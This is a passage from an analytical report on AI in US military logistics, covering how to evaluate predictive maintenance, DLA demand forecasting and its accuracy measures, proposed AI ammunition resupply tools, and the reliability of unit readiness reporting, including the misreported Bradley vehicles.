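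Other changes often accompany predictive maintenance software, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The Navy chose the destroyer USS *Mason* for its first shipboard trial partly because workers could install the sensors during an upcoming overhaul, but the overhaul itself should also reduce breakdowns. The V-22 Osprey aircraft will pose the same problem on a larger scale. A Marine Corps (2026) briefing sets out a fleet-wide move to AI-enabled predictive maintenance alongside redesigned drive parts and improved engine housings, so if Ospreys break down less often in 2030, the better parts may be the reason.

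Only the Navy had measures designed to assess predictive maintenance, but they track the types of maintenance done rather than how much equipment is ready. For example, the Navy aimed to reduce reactive repairs from 40 percent of F/A-18 maintenance in 2021 to 20 percent in 2025. A squadron could reach that target without preventing any failures. If 40 of its 100 jobs are repairs after a breakdown and it adds 100 early replacements, the reactive share drops to 20 percent, but the same 40 breakdowns still happen. It would be harder to improve the number of failures per flying hour this way.

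According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the Pentagon had no standard way to mark a part that mechanics had removed because of a forecast that it would fail. The Air Force counted such removals each month with its own software, but without a common label, analysts can't reliably trace those parts through the supply system to find out which were failing.

### How a staggered rollout would test the effect

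The services could learn much more by randomising the order in which units receive the software, since they already introduce it gradually. The Marine Corps began with 20 trucks in 2020 and planned to equip up to 300 in fiscal year 2022, while the Navy went from one destroyer to three.

Imagine 12 squadrons that fly the same helicopter. Planners draw lots, and three squadrons start using the software every six months until all 12 have it. After the second group has had time to use it, six squadrons have the software and six are still waiting. Suppose the average mission-capable rate has risen from 60 to 66 percent in the first six and from 60 to 64 percent in the others. The estimated effect is then:

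(66 − 60) − (64 − 60) = 2 percentage points

Without the waiting squadrons as a comparison, the service would have credited the software with all six points, although four of them came from something that helped every squadron, such as a better budget for parts. The other two points may still be worth having, because in a fleet of 500 helicopters they mean ten more can fly on an average day.

Drawing lots to decide which units adopt predictive maintenance first keeps the order from depending on enthusiasm. The Air Force chose the B-1 and the KC-135 for deeper trials partly because the people in charge of maintaining them had pushed for reform. Those people may well be good at improving maintenance even without new software.

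The trial would be more informative if the sensors and the model ran in all 12 squadrons, with routine alerts hidden from mechanics in the waiting squadrons. Analysts could then see how many flagged parts later failed, which they can't do once a mechanic has replaced the part. Alerts about dangerous faults would have to reach every squadron immediately.

If the first squadrons to get the software use its forecasts to claim scarce pumps, the waiting squadrons will have more grounded helicopters, and the software will look better than it is. Planners could prevent this by fixing each squadron's share of spares in advance, or by measuring the whole fleet's rate as well. They should also count every squadron from its assigned start date, even if its mechanics ignore the alerts, as the *Mason*'s crew did at first. Leaving those squadrons out would hide the fact that alerts don't improve readiness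 when nobody acts on them.

Twelve squadrons might be too few to detect a two-point effect. If the change in a squadron's rate typically varies by six points for reasons unrelated to the software, a comparison of six squadrons with another six has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a two-point effect would be hard to distinguish from that variation. The service would need more squadrons or a longer trial, and it would have to withhold the software from some units for longer than their commanders might like.

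### The tanker parts that ran out

In April 2018 a KC-135 tanker landed at Rota, Spain, with a failed hydraulic pump. The base had no spare, so the aircraft sat there for five days. According to Federal News Network's *Air Force has high hopes AI can boost aircraft readiness*, the same thing happened with this type of pump about two dozen times in four years, and the Air Force put the cost of the downtime at $6.6 million, or roughly $275,000 each time.

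Predictive maintenance should work well on this kind of problem, because mechanics can replace a weak pump at home before it strands a tanker abroad. Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State, whose tanker wing GAO's auditors later visited, started such a programme in 2019. Mullen (2019), an Air Force sergeant writing for the wing, reported that mechanics would replace parts at the end of their estimated life, and that the Air Force expected to save millions of dollars across its ageing fleet.

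The Air Force deliberately picked KC-135 components for which it had enough spares, but GAO found that replacements were no longer available after three years.

A sufficient stock of spares can run out in that time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet's pumps last 1,000 flying hours on average and 100 wear out each year. The depot repairs 100 a year, and there are 30 spares in stock. If mechanics start replacing pumps at about 900 hours, just before they would fail, the fleet will need about 111 a year. The spares will then run out in less than three years, even if every forecast is correct. False alarms would use them up sooner, and so would replacing all the pumps already near the end of their lives in the programme's first months. Any fleet that replaces parts earlier will use more of them unless the forecasts also let it keep other parts longer.

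As an exception to supply rules, depots and the Defense Logistics Agency let units in the pilot programmes hand in parts that were about to fail, instead of waiting for them to break. This gives the depot something to overhaul, but it doesn't provide the 11 additional pumps. The Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office, which ran the programme, had no authority to increase stocks of spares. Officials told GAO that a lack of parts was also limiting predictive maintenance on the B-1.

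If there is no spare pump in stock, a correct forecast can't keep the tanker flying for long. Mechanics can take a pump from another aircraft, but that aircraft is then grounded instead. A shortage of mechanics also limits the use of forecasts, since a unit with a backlog of broken aircraft has little time for one that still works. Maintenance staff at one site told GAO's auditors that even the separate paperwork for predictive maintenance took time away from more urgent jobs.

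### What has changed since the audit

GAO made 16 recommendations in 2022. By January 2026 the services had carried out nine and left seven open, according to GAO's own tracking:

| Recommendation | Army | Marine Corps | Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put one organisation in charge | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Write a plan with milestones | Done | Open | Done | Done |
| Set measures and goals | Open | Open | Done | Open |
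| Monitor and report results | Open | Open | Done | Open |

Six of the seven open recommendations concern measuring or monitoring results. The Army expects to have measures in 2027, once its first permanent programmes start. The Air Force had aimed to finish its measures by December 2025 but had given GAO no update by January 2026. The Marine Corps was waiting for pilot studies that the Navy Department had expected to finish in 2024.

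The Navy has gone furthest in measuring results. Its aviation and ship commands now track measures such as the average time between failures and the hours of unscheduled maintenance per flying hour, and its guidance has called for annual reports since April 2025. These measures are better than the share of reactive repairs because replacing more parts early doesn't automatically improve them. The Navy would still need comparison groups to separate the effect of the software from that of better parts or more mechanics.

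The Air Force has expanded its predictive maintenance programme considerably. Air Force Materiel Command reports that the main tool, PANDA, covers 16 types of aircraft and routinely produces more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts. That figure measures how much advice mechanics receive. To judge how this advice affects readiness, we would also need the Air Force to report how many alerts were correct, how often mechanics acted on them, and how often the necessary part was in stock.

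AMATS, a newer Air Force software tool, began with mechanics who were tired of guessing what had broken. *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a 'revolution' in aircraft maintenance* (Roza, 2026) reports that the software reads detailed fault data from the C-130J transport aircraft, identifies what broke and why, and forecasts when it may happen again. The Air Force had not bought access to this data with the aircraft because it believed the C-130J could largely diagnose itself. Mechanics often resorted to "swaptronics", replacing one expensive part after another until the fault went away.

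Roza reports that AMATS has already saved $180 million in maintenance costs. Better diagnosis probably explains part of this, since a mechanic who finds the faulty part at the first attempt doesn't replace working ones. Better diagnosis should also ease the shortage of spares, whereas replacing parts early tends to worsen it. The saving doesn't measure how many more C-130Js can fly. The fleet has plenty of room to improve, since it met its mission-capable goal in only one of the ten years to 2024.

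The Marine Corps is still developing its predictive maintenance tools for aircraft. In April 2026 Lieutenant General William Swan, who heads Marine aviation, put its average mission-capable rate at 62 to 64 percent, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply, predictive maintenance* (2026). The Marines planned to give their Maintenance Assessment Tool to a unit in Yuma, Arizona, that summer. The tool uses maintenance records and expected operating conditions to estimate when parts will break. If Yuma's rate rises, the Marines will need to compare it with the rate of a similar unit without the tool to judge whether the tool caused the increase.

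The Marines are starting with supply, which might help them avoid the KC-135's difficulties. They have catalogued every consumable item for the F-35 and used prototype software to design two trial packages of parts. The fighter badly needs the parts. Its fully mission-capable rate fell to 25 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026). GAO's 2022 audit did not cover the F-35, which has its own maintenance software.

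Swan said "90% or so" would be good enough for the forecasts. If he meant replacing a part only when it is at least 90 percent likely to fail, that threshold is far above the 20 percent in the earlier pump example, and the Marines will miss many failures. Such a high threshold can still make sense when spares are scarce.

Boeing has developed a system that monitors the health of components on the C-17 transport aircraft in near real time, and mechanics in the Royal Australian Air Force have used it during maintenance checks (Boeing, 2026). Boeing says the system raises the fleet's readiness and reliability, but because Boeing makes it, the claim needs support from air forces' own figures. Several countries fly the C-17, and if they adopt the system at different times, they could compare their aircraft's availability before and after adoption, much as in the staggered trial.

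## How do AI tools forecast the parts, fuel and ammunition a force will need?

Forecasting tools estimate how much of each item a force will use over the coming weeks or years, so that supply staff can buy and move it before units run out. They base these estimates on past orders, planned activity or the condition of equipment. Parts that units rarely order are the hardest to forecast, and forecasts that were accurate in peacetime can be badly wrong once a war starts.

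### Past orders, planned activity and equipment condition

The simplest forecast is an average of past orders. A common refinement gives more weight to recent months. Suppose a planner forecast 10 pumps for last month but units ordered 15, and the latest month gets a weight of 0.2. The next forecast is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11 pumps. A low weight prevents one odd month from triggering a large purchase, but it also makes the forecast slow to follow a real change in demand.

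The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) supplies most of the consumable items that US forces use, from clothing and fuel to repair parts. It still forecasts demand largely from past orders. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) describes five statistical methods, each based on one kind of historical data, such as orders or delivery times.

A forecast based on planned activity multiplies that activity by a usage rate. If a squadron plans to fly 600 hours, wears out a tyre every 50 hours and burns 800 gallons an hour, it needs 12 tyres and 480,000 gallons of fuel. An artillery planner can likewise multiply the number of targets by the rounds needed for each.

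To forecast parts, planners at Army depots enter how many machines they will overhaul and what work each one needs, often years ahead, and software matches each job to a parts list. If a depot will overhaul 40 engines and usually replaces a certain seal in 30 percent of them, the forecast is 12 seals.

The Army has had poor results with this method, though it should work better than repeating last year's orders. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) found that the forecasts the Army sent to the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) averaged only 20 percent accuracy in fiscal year 2021. The Army overstated its needs for some parts by $202 million and ordered $148 million of others that it had not forecast. DLA's accuracy figure for all the services was also 20 percent. When one item ran short, a depot spent $2.8 million on parts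 to build it. Changed overhaul plans and outdated parts lists are likely causes, but the Army had not kept the records the auditors needed to recreate its forecasts.

DLA therefore compares the services' forecasts with its own before buying. The U.S. Air Force, for example, tells DLA how many of each part it expects a given base or depot to order each month. DLA queries large changes in the services' forecasts and large differences from its own, and Army depot staff have to justify any that shift an item's annual total by $50,000. According to Bella, the customers' forecasts improve on DLA's statistical ones only 25 percent of the time.

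Fuel demand is easier to forecast in total than by location. DLA projected a 4 percent rise in energy demand for fiscal year 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, but ships need fuel in a particular sea and week. In fiscal year 2025, DLA supported 46 refuellings at sea for the US command in the Middle East, averaging more than 900,000 gallons each. If two of these moved to another ocean, the global total would hardly change, but planners would have to supply nearly two million gallons there instead.

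Forecasts based on equipment condition add up the failure risks of individual machines. If 100 pumps each have a 10 percent chance of failing next month and another 900 each have a 1 percent chance, the fleet should need about 19 replacement pumps (10 + 9). The total can be useful even when nobody can tell which pumps will fail, as long as the percentages match actual failure rates. The method doesn't help forecast ammunition needs, which depend on how much units fire.

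### Scoring a forecast for a part that nobody orders

A common definition of forecast accuracy is:

Accuracy = 1 − (total absolute error ÷ total demand)

The absolute error is the difference between the forecast and actual demand, whether the forecast was too high or too low. If units order 100 filters in a month and the forecast was 90, the error is 10 filters, or 10 percent of demand, and the accuracy is 90 percent.

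Units might order a particular valve in only two months of the year, four in one month and two in the other. A planner who forecasts 0.5 a month gets the annual total of six exactly right. A second planner forecasts zero every month.

| | Error in the month with 4 orders | Error in the month with 2 orders | Error in the ten months with none | Total error | Error as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
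| Forecast of 0.5 a month | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 167% |
| Forecast of zero | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 100% |

The correct annual forecast scores minus 67 percent for accuracy, and the forecast of zero scores 0 percent. A manager who chose forecasts by this score would pick the forecast of zero and stock no valves, and six repairs would have to wait.

This is a large problem for DLA, because about 80 percent of its five million items average zero orders a year. When DLA hired the consulting firm Accenture to test AI forecasting, the team first checked whether the usual scores could be used to identify a good forecast. For its *AI Demand Forecasting* (2019), Accenture made up four "forecasts" from each item's actual orders in 2017: the true average, 10 percent above it, 10 percent below it, and zero. A sound score should rank the true average first. For items with orders on fewer than five days a year,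 none of the seven scores did, and six of them ranked zero first.

The exception was DLA's own main score, demand plan accuracy, which has a different flaw. According to Accenture, a period with no orders counts as 100 percent accurate, whatever the forecast was. In any other period, the score is 1 minus the ratio of error to demand, with a minimum of zero.

When this measure is applied to the valve month by month, the better forecast, 0.5, scores 86 percent and the forecast of zero scores 83 percent. But a forecast of two valves every month scores 96 percent, even though DLA would buy 24 valves to meet a demand for six. The 20 valves forecast for the ten months without demand don't lower the score. Accenture scored by quarter, which leaves fewer periods without demand but doesn't remove the flaw. For items that units order more often, the team found the opposite bias, and a forecast 10 percent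 too low usually scored best.

### What DLA's 60 and 85 percent measure

DLA plans adequately for roughly 60 percent of its items. Half of the rest are over-planned, with too much stock for the demand, and half are under-planned. Bella puts the accuracy of DLA's published forecast at 47 percent, compared with 50 percent for a naive forecast that just repeats past demand. DLA's forecasts also run about 15 percent too high overall, which ties up money in excess stock.

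The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) has a goal of 85 percent accuracy, but its publications describe the goal differently. The *DLA Fiscal 2025 Annual Report* states the goal as "85% accurate demand forecasts for weapon systems" by the end of fiscal year 2026. An article on the agency's website, *DLA Troop Support begins journey to predictive data with AI integration* (Swank, 2026), describes an agency-wide goal of 85 percent "planned support accuracy" by September 2026. Neither publication gives a formula alongside the goal.

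| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% | Share of items that DLA plans adequately |
| 47% | Accuracy of DLA's published forecasts |
| 50% | Accuracy of a forecast that repeats past demand |
| 20% | Accuracy of the forecasts the services send to DLA (fiscal year 2021) |
| 85% | DLA's goal for September 2026, worded in two ways |

The difficulty of the goal depends on the formula. If the goal refers to the share of items planned adequately, DLA has to fix 25 of every 40 items it now plans badly. If it refers to forecast accuracy, the error has to fall from 53 percent of demand to 15 percent, which would be hard because the current methods can't beat a naive forecast. And if DLA counts every period without orders as a perfect forecast, it could raise its average accuracy by including more items that nobody orders. Outsiders would need the formula and the list of items DLA counted to judge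 the result.

Mechanics care more about how often a part is in stock. DLA reports that in fiscal year 2025 it filled 87.7 percent of requirements for the KC-135 tanker, 87.5 percent for the Abrams tank and 76.6 percent for one armoured version of the Army's newer light truck. But if a tanker repair needs five different parts and each has an independent 87.7 percent chance of being in stock, mechanics will have all five only about 52 percent of the time.

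### What machine learning adds

A statistical method that uses only past orders can't account for a deployment next spring. Machine learning can weigh many inputs, such as maintenance schedules, unit movements, weather and suppliers' records. It can also learn which forecasting method suits each item. Accenture mostly tested this second use because the team was short of time and historical data on the items.

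The team built nine forecasting models. Some were simple, like the weighted average of past orders. One type, designed for irregular demand, separately estimates the chance that a part will be ordered in a given month and the usual size of an order. For the valve, the chance is 1 in 6 and the usual size is 3, which multiply to the same 0.5 a month as before. The separate figures are more useful to a storekeeper than the 0.5, because they show that orders tend to be for three valves and that one valve on the shelf won't fill most of them. Four of the nine models were neural networks, which can learn more complicated patterns.

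Another neural network then weighted the nine forecasts for each item based on the item's characteristics. The team trained the system on data from earlier years, used it to forecast 2018, and compared the results with those of DLA's existing software for about 48,000 items. The system improved DLA's accuracy score by an average of 3.5 percentage points and reduced forecasting errors by about $105 million a year.

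About $102 million of that reduction came from forecasts that had been too high, and only about $3 million from forecasts that had been too low. The system would therefore have helped DLA avoid buying unneeded parts but would have done little about the shortages that keep aircraft on the ground. The $105 million is a reduction in forecast error, measured by the value of the parts, not a cash saving. Accenture warns that such figures don't translate directly into lower costs.

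The gain would also be smaller across DLA's whole catalogue. The test covered only items with orders on at least five days in the year, and the team had added the 25,000 most frequently ordered items to its sample. In earlier tests, neural networks did best on items with orders on 120 or more days a year, but they could not beat the simple weighted average on items with orders on 5 to 14 days. An item ordered only twice a year gives a neural network little pattern to learn.

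DLA did not put the 2019 system into use. The team had trained its models on offline government laptops, partly because the agency had nowhere better to run them. DLA has since set up a dedicated computing environment for machine learning and revived the project in July 2025. One aim is to plan by weapon system or by a part's effect on readiness, so that planners give a cheap seal more attention than its order history would justify if lacking it would ground a bomber.

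### Five spares in peace and in war

Accenture recommended forecasting demand for the most rarely ordered parts as a range with probabilities instead of a single number. A planner can then estimate how likely a given stock is to last until the next delivery.

The Poisson distribution is a standard way to calculate this. It gives the probability of *k* events when events occur independently and average *m* per period:

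P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

Suppose a unit needs an average of two valves in the time it takes to get more. Adding the probabilities that it will need zero to five valves gives 98 percent, so a stock of five will almost always last. If a war triples the average to six, the same stock will last only 45 percent of the time, and the unit would need 11 valves to get back to 98 percent.

Tripling the flying hours would have this effect, and so would tripling the delivery time, which could happen if ships have to take a longer route or the factory has a queue. If flying hours and delivery time both triple, the average rises to 18, and the chance that five valves will last is less than one in a thousand.

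Past orders are a poor guide when a war starts. If demand has been steady at two a month and jumps to six, a forecast that gives each new month a weight of 0.2 will still be just under four after three months of war. DLA can't make up the difference quickly, since 70 percent of the items it stocks take more than six months to arrive from the supplier.

A forecast based on planned activity can change as soon as planners enter the wartime flying hours, but its weakness is that the usage rate comes from peacetime. In a war, crews may fly from rougher airfields with heavier loads, and the enemy damages parts that seldom wear out. The Poisson calculation is probably also too optimistic in wartime. It assumes that each need arises independently, but one missile strike on an airfield may create a need for ten valves in an afternoon.

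### The models and bots that DLA already uses

DLA's model for forecasting delivery times is the machine-learning project that has most clearly changed the agency's decisions. The model is a random forest, which combines the estimates of many decision trees, and was trained on ten years of purchases. Bella reports that it should cut the error in estimated delivery times by 32 days. In March 2025, DLA changed the delivery times it uses for 165,000 items based on the model's recommendations.

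An error of 32 days matters because the number of parts units need during resupply depends on how long resupply takes. Suppose units need one valve every 30 days on average and DLA believes that delivery takes 60 days. They will need an average of two valves during that time, and a stock of five will be enough 98 percent of the time. If delivery really takes 92 days, they will need an average of just over three, and five will be enough only about 91 percent of the time.

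DLA did not accept all the model's recommendations. Staff couldn't easily see how the model had reached them, and the planning office made exceptions to win enough support to go ahead. Some exceptions may have been wise, since an experienced buyer may know that a supplier has just closed a factory. DLA could find out which ones were by comparing the model's estimate and the human's with the actual delivery date for each exception.

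Better data can improve a forecast as much as a better model can. Bella gives the example of Army units that use ten of an item every week but place one order for 130 each quarter. DLA sees no orders for months and then a large spike, although the units' demand is steady. Supply specialists call this the bullwhip effect, because the swings grow as orders pass up the supply chain.

The Army now shares its internal usage data for Bradley fighting vehicle parts with DLA. In simulations, the data improved forecast accuracy by 8 percent for frequently ordered items, but almost 80 percent of items showed no improvement. DLA began using the data for the items that benefited in July 2025. The small share of items that benefited is disappointing but not surprising, because seeing every order helps when a steady pattern underlies the spikes in demand, and many parts have no such pattern.

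DLA also runs automated agents, but its published figures suggest that they mostly process transactions. In its report for fiscal year 2025, DLA counted 182 active bots and said they had saved 254,000 hours, about the working time of 120 full-time employees. It described 49 of them as robotic process automation, which normally means software that follows fixed steps, such as copying a figure from one system to another. DLA's chief information officer said that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were running autonomously by September 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). Because the two counts are so close, some of these agents may be the earlier bots under a new name.

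Saving hours is a benefit, but the hours saved don't measure whether the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) bought the right parts. Automation can also make a bad forecast more expensive, because when fewer people look at an order, someone is less likely to question why the agency wants 24 valves. DLA already processes 94 percent of its orders automatically.

### A proposal for supplying artillery with ammunition

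Ammunition demand can change within hours, so quarterly order histories are of little use to an artillery unit in combat. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes using AI to plan the resupply. The tool would extend the Maven Smart System, an AI decision support system that US commands use mainly for targeting. The resupply tool does not exist yet, although parts of it may be in development.

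| Step | What staffs do now | What the proposed software would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Estimate needs from the pace of operations, planned targets and the enemy's situation | Use the current and planned targets already in Maven |
| Stock reports | Collect each unit's figures for stock, usage and expected needs over the next 24 to 72 hours | Take in digital reports and connect them to the firing plan |
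| Order | Check the reports, find out what is available and write the order by hand | Keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send |
| Distribution | Agree on vehicles, routes and timing with every unit involved | Plan loads and routes on a live map, much as parcel companies do |

Maven is a sensible starting point for forecasting ammunition because it already holds the targets. Faster targeting also makes resupply more urgent, since guns that receive targets sooner will use up their shells faster. But a list of planned targets leaves out any that nobody has found yet. A forecast based only on the list would be too low whenever the enemy does something unexpected, so planners would need to add an allowance based on how much similar units have fired before.

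The stock reports, known as LOGSTATs, are the weak point. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that they have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Suppose an artillery battery reports 600 shells in the morning and plans to fire 200 by evening and another 300 overnight. The software calculates that 100 will remain at dawn and schedules a delivery for then. If the battery had already fired 150 of the 600 shells it reported, it will run out before dawn, 50 short of what the plan requires. A faster system would produce the same wrong order sooner. An enemy who could falsify the reports might also cause such a shortage.

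An Army project called LOG TAK is trying to make these reports digital, faster and less prone to error. A tired sergeant could still enter figures on a phone or tablet without counting the shells, but software could compare the reported stock with the fire missions that Maven has sent. In the example, it could flag that the battery had received orders to fire 150 shells since the last count and request a new count. If a report is missing, the software should treat the unit's needs as unknown instead of assuming that it needs nothing.

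A commander would still approve the order, but a busy one may not closely check a draft that arrives ready to send. The draft would be safer if it showed the age of each stock figure beside the quantity. The commander could then see, for example, that one battery's figure was 20 minutes old and another's was from yesterday.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for gains in resupply like those from Maven in targeting, where 20 people in 2022 did work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison is between different operations almost two decades apart, and it doesn't measure resupply. They expect getting the data to be harder than writing the software, because individual units keep much of it in spreadsheets and slides in their own formats.

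### The Marine Corps "logistics decision engine"

The Marine Corps is testing software called Manifest to plan supplies for its widely separated units in the Pacific, according to Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). A planner there may spend several days combining supply levels and maintenance records from separate databases. Manifest combines records of individual repairs and stocks with data on more than 4 million suppliers and 16 million parts, loaded by its maker, Tagup. It then produces alternative supply plans and shows how each would affect readiness, cost and risk. Marines can also ask it questions in ordinary language.

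The Marine command in the Pacific wants to know whether the software can do this in hours or less, but it has published no results from the test. Tagup says that Marine medical units using Manifest cut purchasing costs by 25 percent and the amount of material they handled by 30 percent, "with no compromise to readiness". These are the company's own figures, and they are for medical supplies, which pose a different problem from helicopter gearboxes.

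A stock reduction can also look harmless for years. In the valve example, holding four spares instead of five saves 20 percent, and in peacetime the chance of having enough falls only from 98 to 95 percent, which few commanders would notice. At the wartime rate of demand, the same cut lowers the chance from 45 to 29 percent. Anyone who claims that a cut did not harm readiness therefore needs to state the level of demand at which they checked.

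Other Marine projects are at an early stage. The company DEFCON AI announced in June 2026 that it had won a five-year, $115 million agreement to develop prototypes for Marine logistics. According to DefenseScoop, Marine aviation chose the F-35 for its first supply tools because the Marines compete with allies for the same parts, and it has started collecting data for the KC-130J tanker and transport aircraft.

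The Marines could test all of these tools on past exercises. They would give the software only the data that planners had before the exercise, let it choose what to ship, and compare its choices with what the units used. Doing the same for the load that human planners chose would show whether the software leaves units short less often for the same weight of cargo. Exercises don't reproduce war, but a tool that forecasts them poorly is unlikely to do better in combat.

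## Can software assess readiness better than a unit's own report?

Software can compile readiness data in minutes, where staffs would need weeks, and it can apply the same rule to every unit. Speed and consistency do not make its assessments more accurate, because it draws largely on records that the units enter. Pentagon officials have publicly described two ambitious assessment tools without reporting how closely either tool's estimates match inspectors' findings.

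### From four levels to one rating

Every month, a U.S. Army unit works out a level from 1 (best) to 4 in four areas: personnel, equipment and supplies on hand, the condition of the equipment, and training. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting and Force Registration* (2010), the unit's overall rating, or C-level, starts as the worst of the four. A battalion with a 2 for personnel, a 1 for equipment on hand, a 3 for its condition and a 2 for training starts at C-3, meaning it can carry out many, but not all, parts of its mission. The U.S. Army replaced this regulation with a 2022 edition, so some details may have changed.

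The commander may not alter the four levels but may raise or lower the overall rating, with a written explanation. How far depends on the size of the unit:

| Commander of | Change of one level | Change of two levels | Change of three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A battalion or smaller unit | Alone | With a colonel's approval | Army headquarters must approve |
| A brigade | Alone | With a general's approval | Army headquarters must approve |
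| A division or corps | Alone | Alone | Army headquarters must approve |

The battalion's commander could therefore report C-2 alone, but would need a colonel's approval to report C-1.

Units also report on a separate scale whether they can perform their mission, answering "yes", "qualified yes" or "no". A "qualified yes" means the commander expects the unit to succeed but nobody has yet seen it do so. Under the Army's rules, a "no" on any essential task makes the overall answer "no".

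Inside Defense, summarising GAO testimony, reported that the resource ratings of US air forces rose over the five years to fiscal year 2021 while their mission-capability ratings fell. Because the two ratings can move in opposite directions, anyone who builds a model to predict "readiness" has to choose which one it should predict.

### Why commanders may change a rating, and why that worries auditors

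A commander knows things the formula leaves out. The battalion's missing parts may be arriving tomorrow, or its few mechanics may be very experienced. Kimberly Jackson, then the Pentagon official responsible for force readiness, told Military Times (2022) that units with lower ratings can be "very, very able" to do their missions, and that a unit can finish its training and still be unfit for its missions.

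The formula also gives the same starting rating, C-3, to a unit with levels of 1, 1, 1 and 3 and to a unit with four 3s, although the second is in much worse shape. Goethals and Scala (2018), in *Eliminating the Weakest Link Approach to Army Unit Readiness*, argue that this tends to lead commanders to upgrade their units' ratings. They propose a measure that accounts for priorities among the four areas. Under the existing rules, the report still shows all four levels, so a reader can see when a commander has overruled the formula.

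The usual argument against this discretion is that commanders have career incentives to report higher ratings. An older edition of the Army's regulation said that the status report "is not a unit report card" and that nobody should use it to compare commanders. That rule is hard to enforce when the officers who read the report also influence the commander's next job. Marine Corps officials told GAO for a 2011 audit that they deployed only units rated C-1 or C-2, which gave the commander of a C-3 unit a strong reason to upgrade its rating before a deployment. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) goes further and argues that the military itself encourages and sanctions much of its members' dishonesty.

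Commanders also apply the rules differently. GAO's auditors visited 33 Army and 20 Marine units and found that the units counted people and equipment in different ways. A Marine unit at C-3 had to answer "no" when asked whether it could do its mission, but the Army had no such rule, so similar units in the two services could give opposite answers. Almost half of the Marine Corps reports filed between May 2010 and January 2011 were late.

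A later audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *United States Marine Corps Aviation Squadron Aircraft Readiness Reporting* (2018), found similar confusion. At least nine squadrons had misreported aircraft readiness, according to FlightGlobal, and Marine Corps Times (2018) reported that five commanders had overstated how many aircraft were mission capable. One helicopter squadron in California overstated its count by two in December 2017. Even an error that small could lead a headquarters to assign helicopters to a mission they can't fly.

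The inspector general blamed the squadrons' errors on unclear guidance and weak oversight, which is better evidence for inconsistent standards than for careerism. Confused commanders would probably report too few aircraft about as often as too many, while ambitious ones would probably report too many most of the time. An audit that counted errors in both directions would help to distinguish the two causes.

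### The 117 Bradleys

In September 2023, a brigade of the Army's 1st Cavalry Division ended a deployment in Europe and handed over 117 Bradley fighting vehicles. The Army's main logistics system listed 96 of them, or 82 percent, as fully mission capable. The brigade and a contractor then inspected the vehicles together and found that none of them were. One Bradley listed as ready had 36 faults and could not operate.

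The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Management of Repairs to Bradley Fighting Vehicles* (2026) found that the brigade had known about many of the problems. Its inspections in June 2023 had identified 16,000 faults, and its mechanics had repaired 4,000 of them by the handover. That left about 100 unrepaired faults per vehicle, but the brigade did not change the vehicles' status in the system.

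The commander had a partial defence, because two Army regulations define "fully mission capable" differently. One requires a vehicle to be safe, correctly configured and able to perform all its combat missions. The other also rules out any vehicle with a fault from a list in its technical manual. The commander said the brigade had used the first definition, and that most of the Bradleys could run, shoot and communicate. Under the second definition, the system would have listed 116 of the 117 as not mission capable.

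The commander also said a deployed unit could not meet the stricter standard, because ordinary use would soon put a fully repaired Bradley below it again. The brigade had deployed with only about 70 percent of its Bradley mechanics and logistics specialists. An Army official replied that deployed units can meet the standard, but the auditors said the documents offered as proof did not show this.

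The Army has agreed to align the two definitions and expects to publish the second of the revised regulations in early 2027. Aligning them should prevent some honest disagreements. But an inoperable vehicle with 36 faults fails both definitions, so the conflict between them can't explain every error.

Staff who took over the vehicles said the wrong status had given the impression that the vehicles would not need extensive repairs. When the repairs ran late, the Army had to take 97 Bradleys from its stockpile in Germany to equip the next unit. By July 2025 it had repaired 51 of the original 117.

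Taking away commanders' power to adjust ratings would not have prevented this. The error was in the status of individual vehicles, and the share of vehicles that are fully mission capable determines one of the four levels that commanders may not alter. A simple software check might have caught the error by flagging every vehicle that the unit listed as ready despite an open fault serious enough to ground it. The check requires no AI, but it works only if mechanics enter the faults.

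### Live data from 42 systems

The Army uses 42 separate systems for training and readiness, which makes such checks harder because a fault recorded in one system may not appear in another. It has another 58 systems for personnel and 75 for logistics, according to Edwards (2026), in *Army Leaders Leonel Garciga, Michael Obadal Discuss IT Modernization Strategy*.

In November 2025 the Army began using live data in its main readiness review instead of slides, which had taken staff thousands of hours to prepare. Senior leaders can now look up a single vehicle by the number on its bumper, see which of its parts are on back order, and use a language model to search the data.

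The Army is also starting to predict readiness. Its Combined Arms Support Command plans at least ten AI models that use 12 years of records from the main logistics system, the same system that listed 96 of the Bradleys as ready. According to *The Future of Readiness* (Weinerth and Lovato, 2025), one of the first aims is to predict a fleet's readiness from the parts and mechanics it is likely to have. For personnel, the Army has a new dashboard that shows strength, training and retention in each military specialty, but *New Vantage Dashboard Enhances Readiness Reporting* (Kempe, 2026) lists predictive analytics among the dashboard's future additions.

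Live data saves a lot of clerical work, but it also means that a wrong entry reaches a general sooner and may reach more people. The Pentagon is working to add readiness, supply and budget data to the Maven Smart System, according to Defense One (2026), so operations planners could soon see the same vehicle status as repair planners.

### What a deployment costs two years later

The Readiness Decision Impact Model projects how a decision today will affect readiness in later years. It originated in the Marine Corps during a redesign of the force, and the Pentagon's readiness office developed it with the Corps. According to Defense One's *Data and DOD's pivot from 'fight tonight'* (2021), the original aim was to trace a senior leader's decision down to its effect on a single unit.

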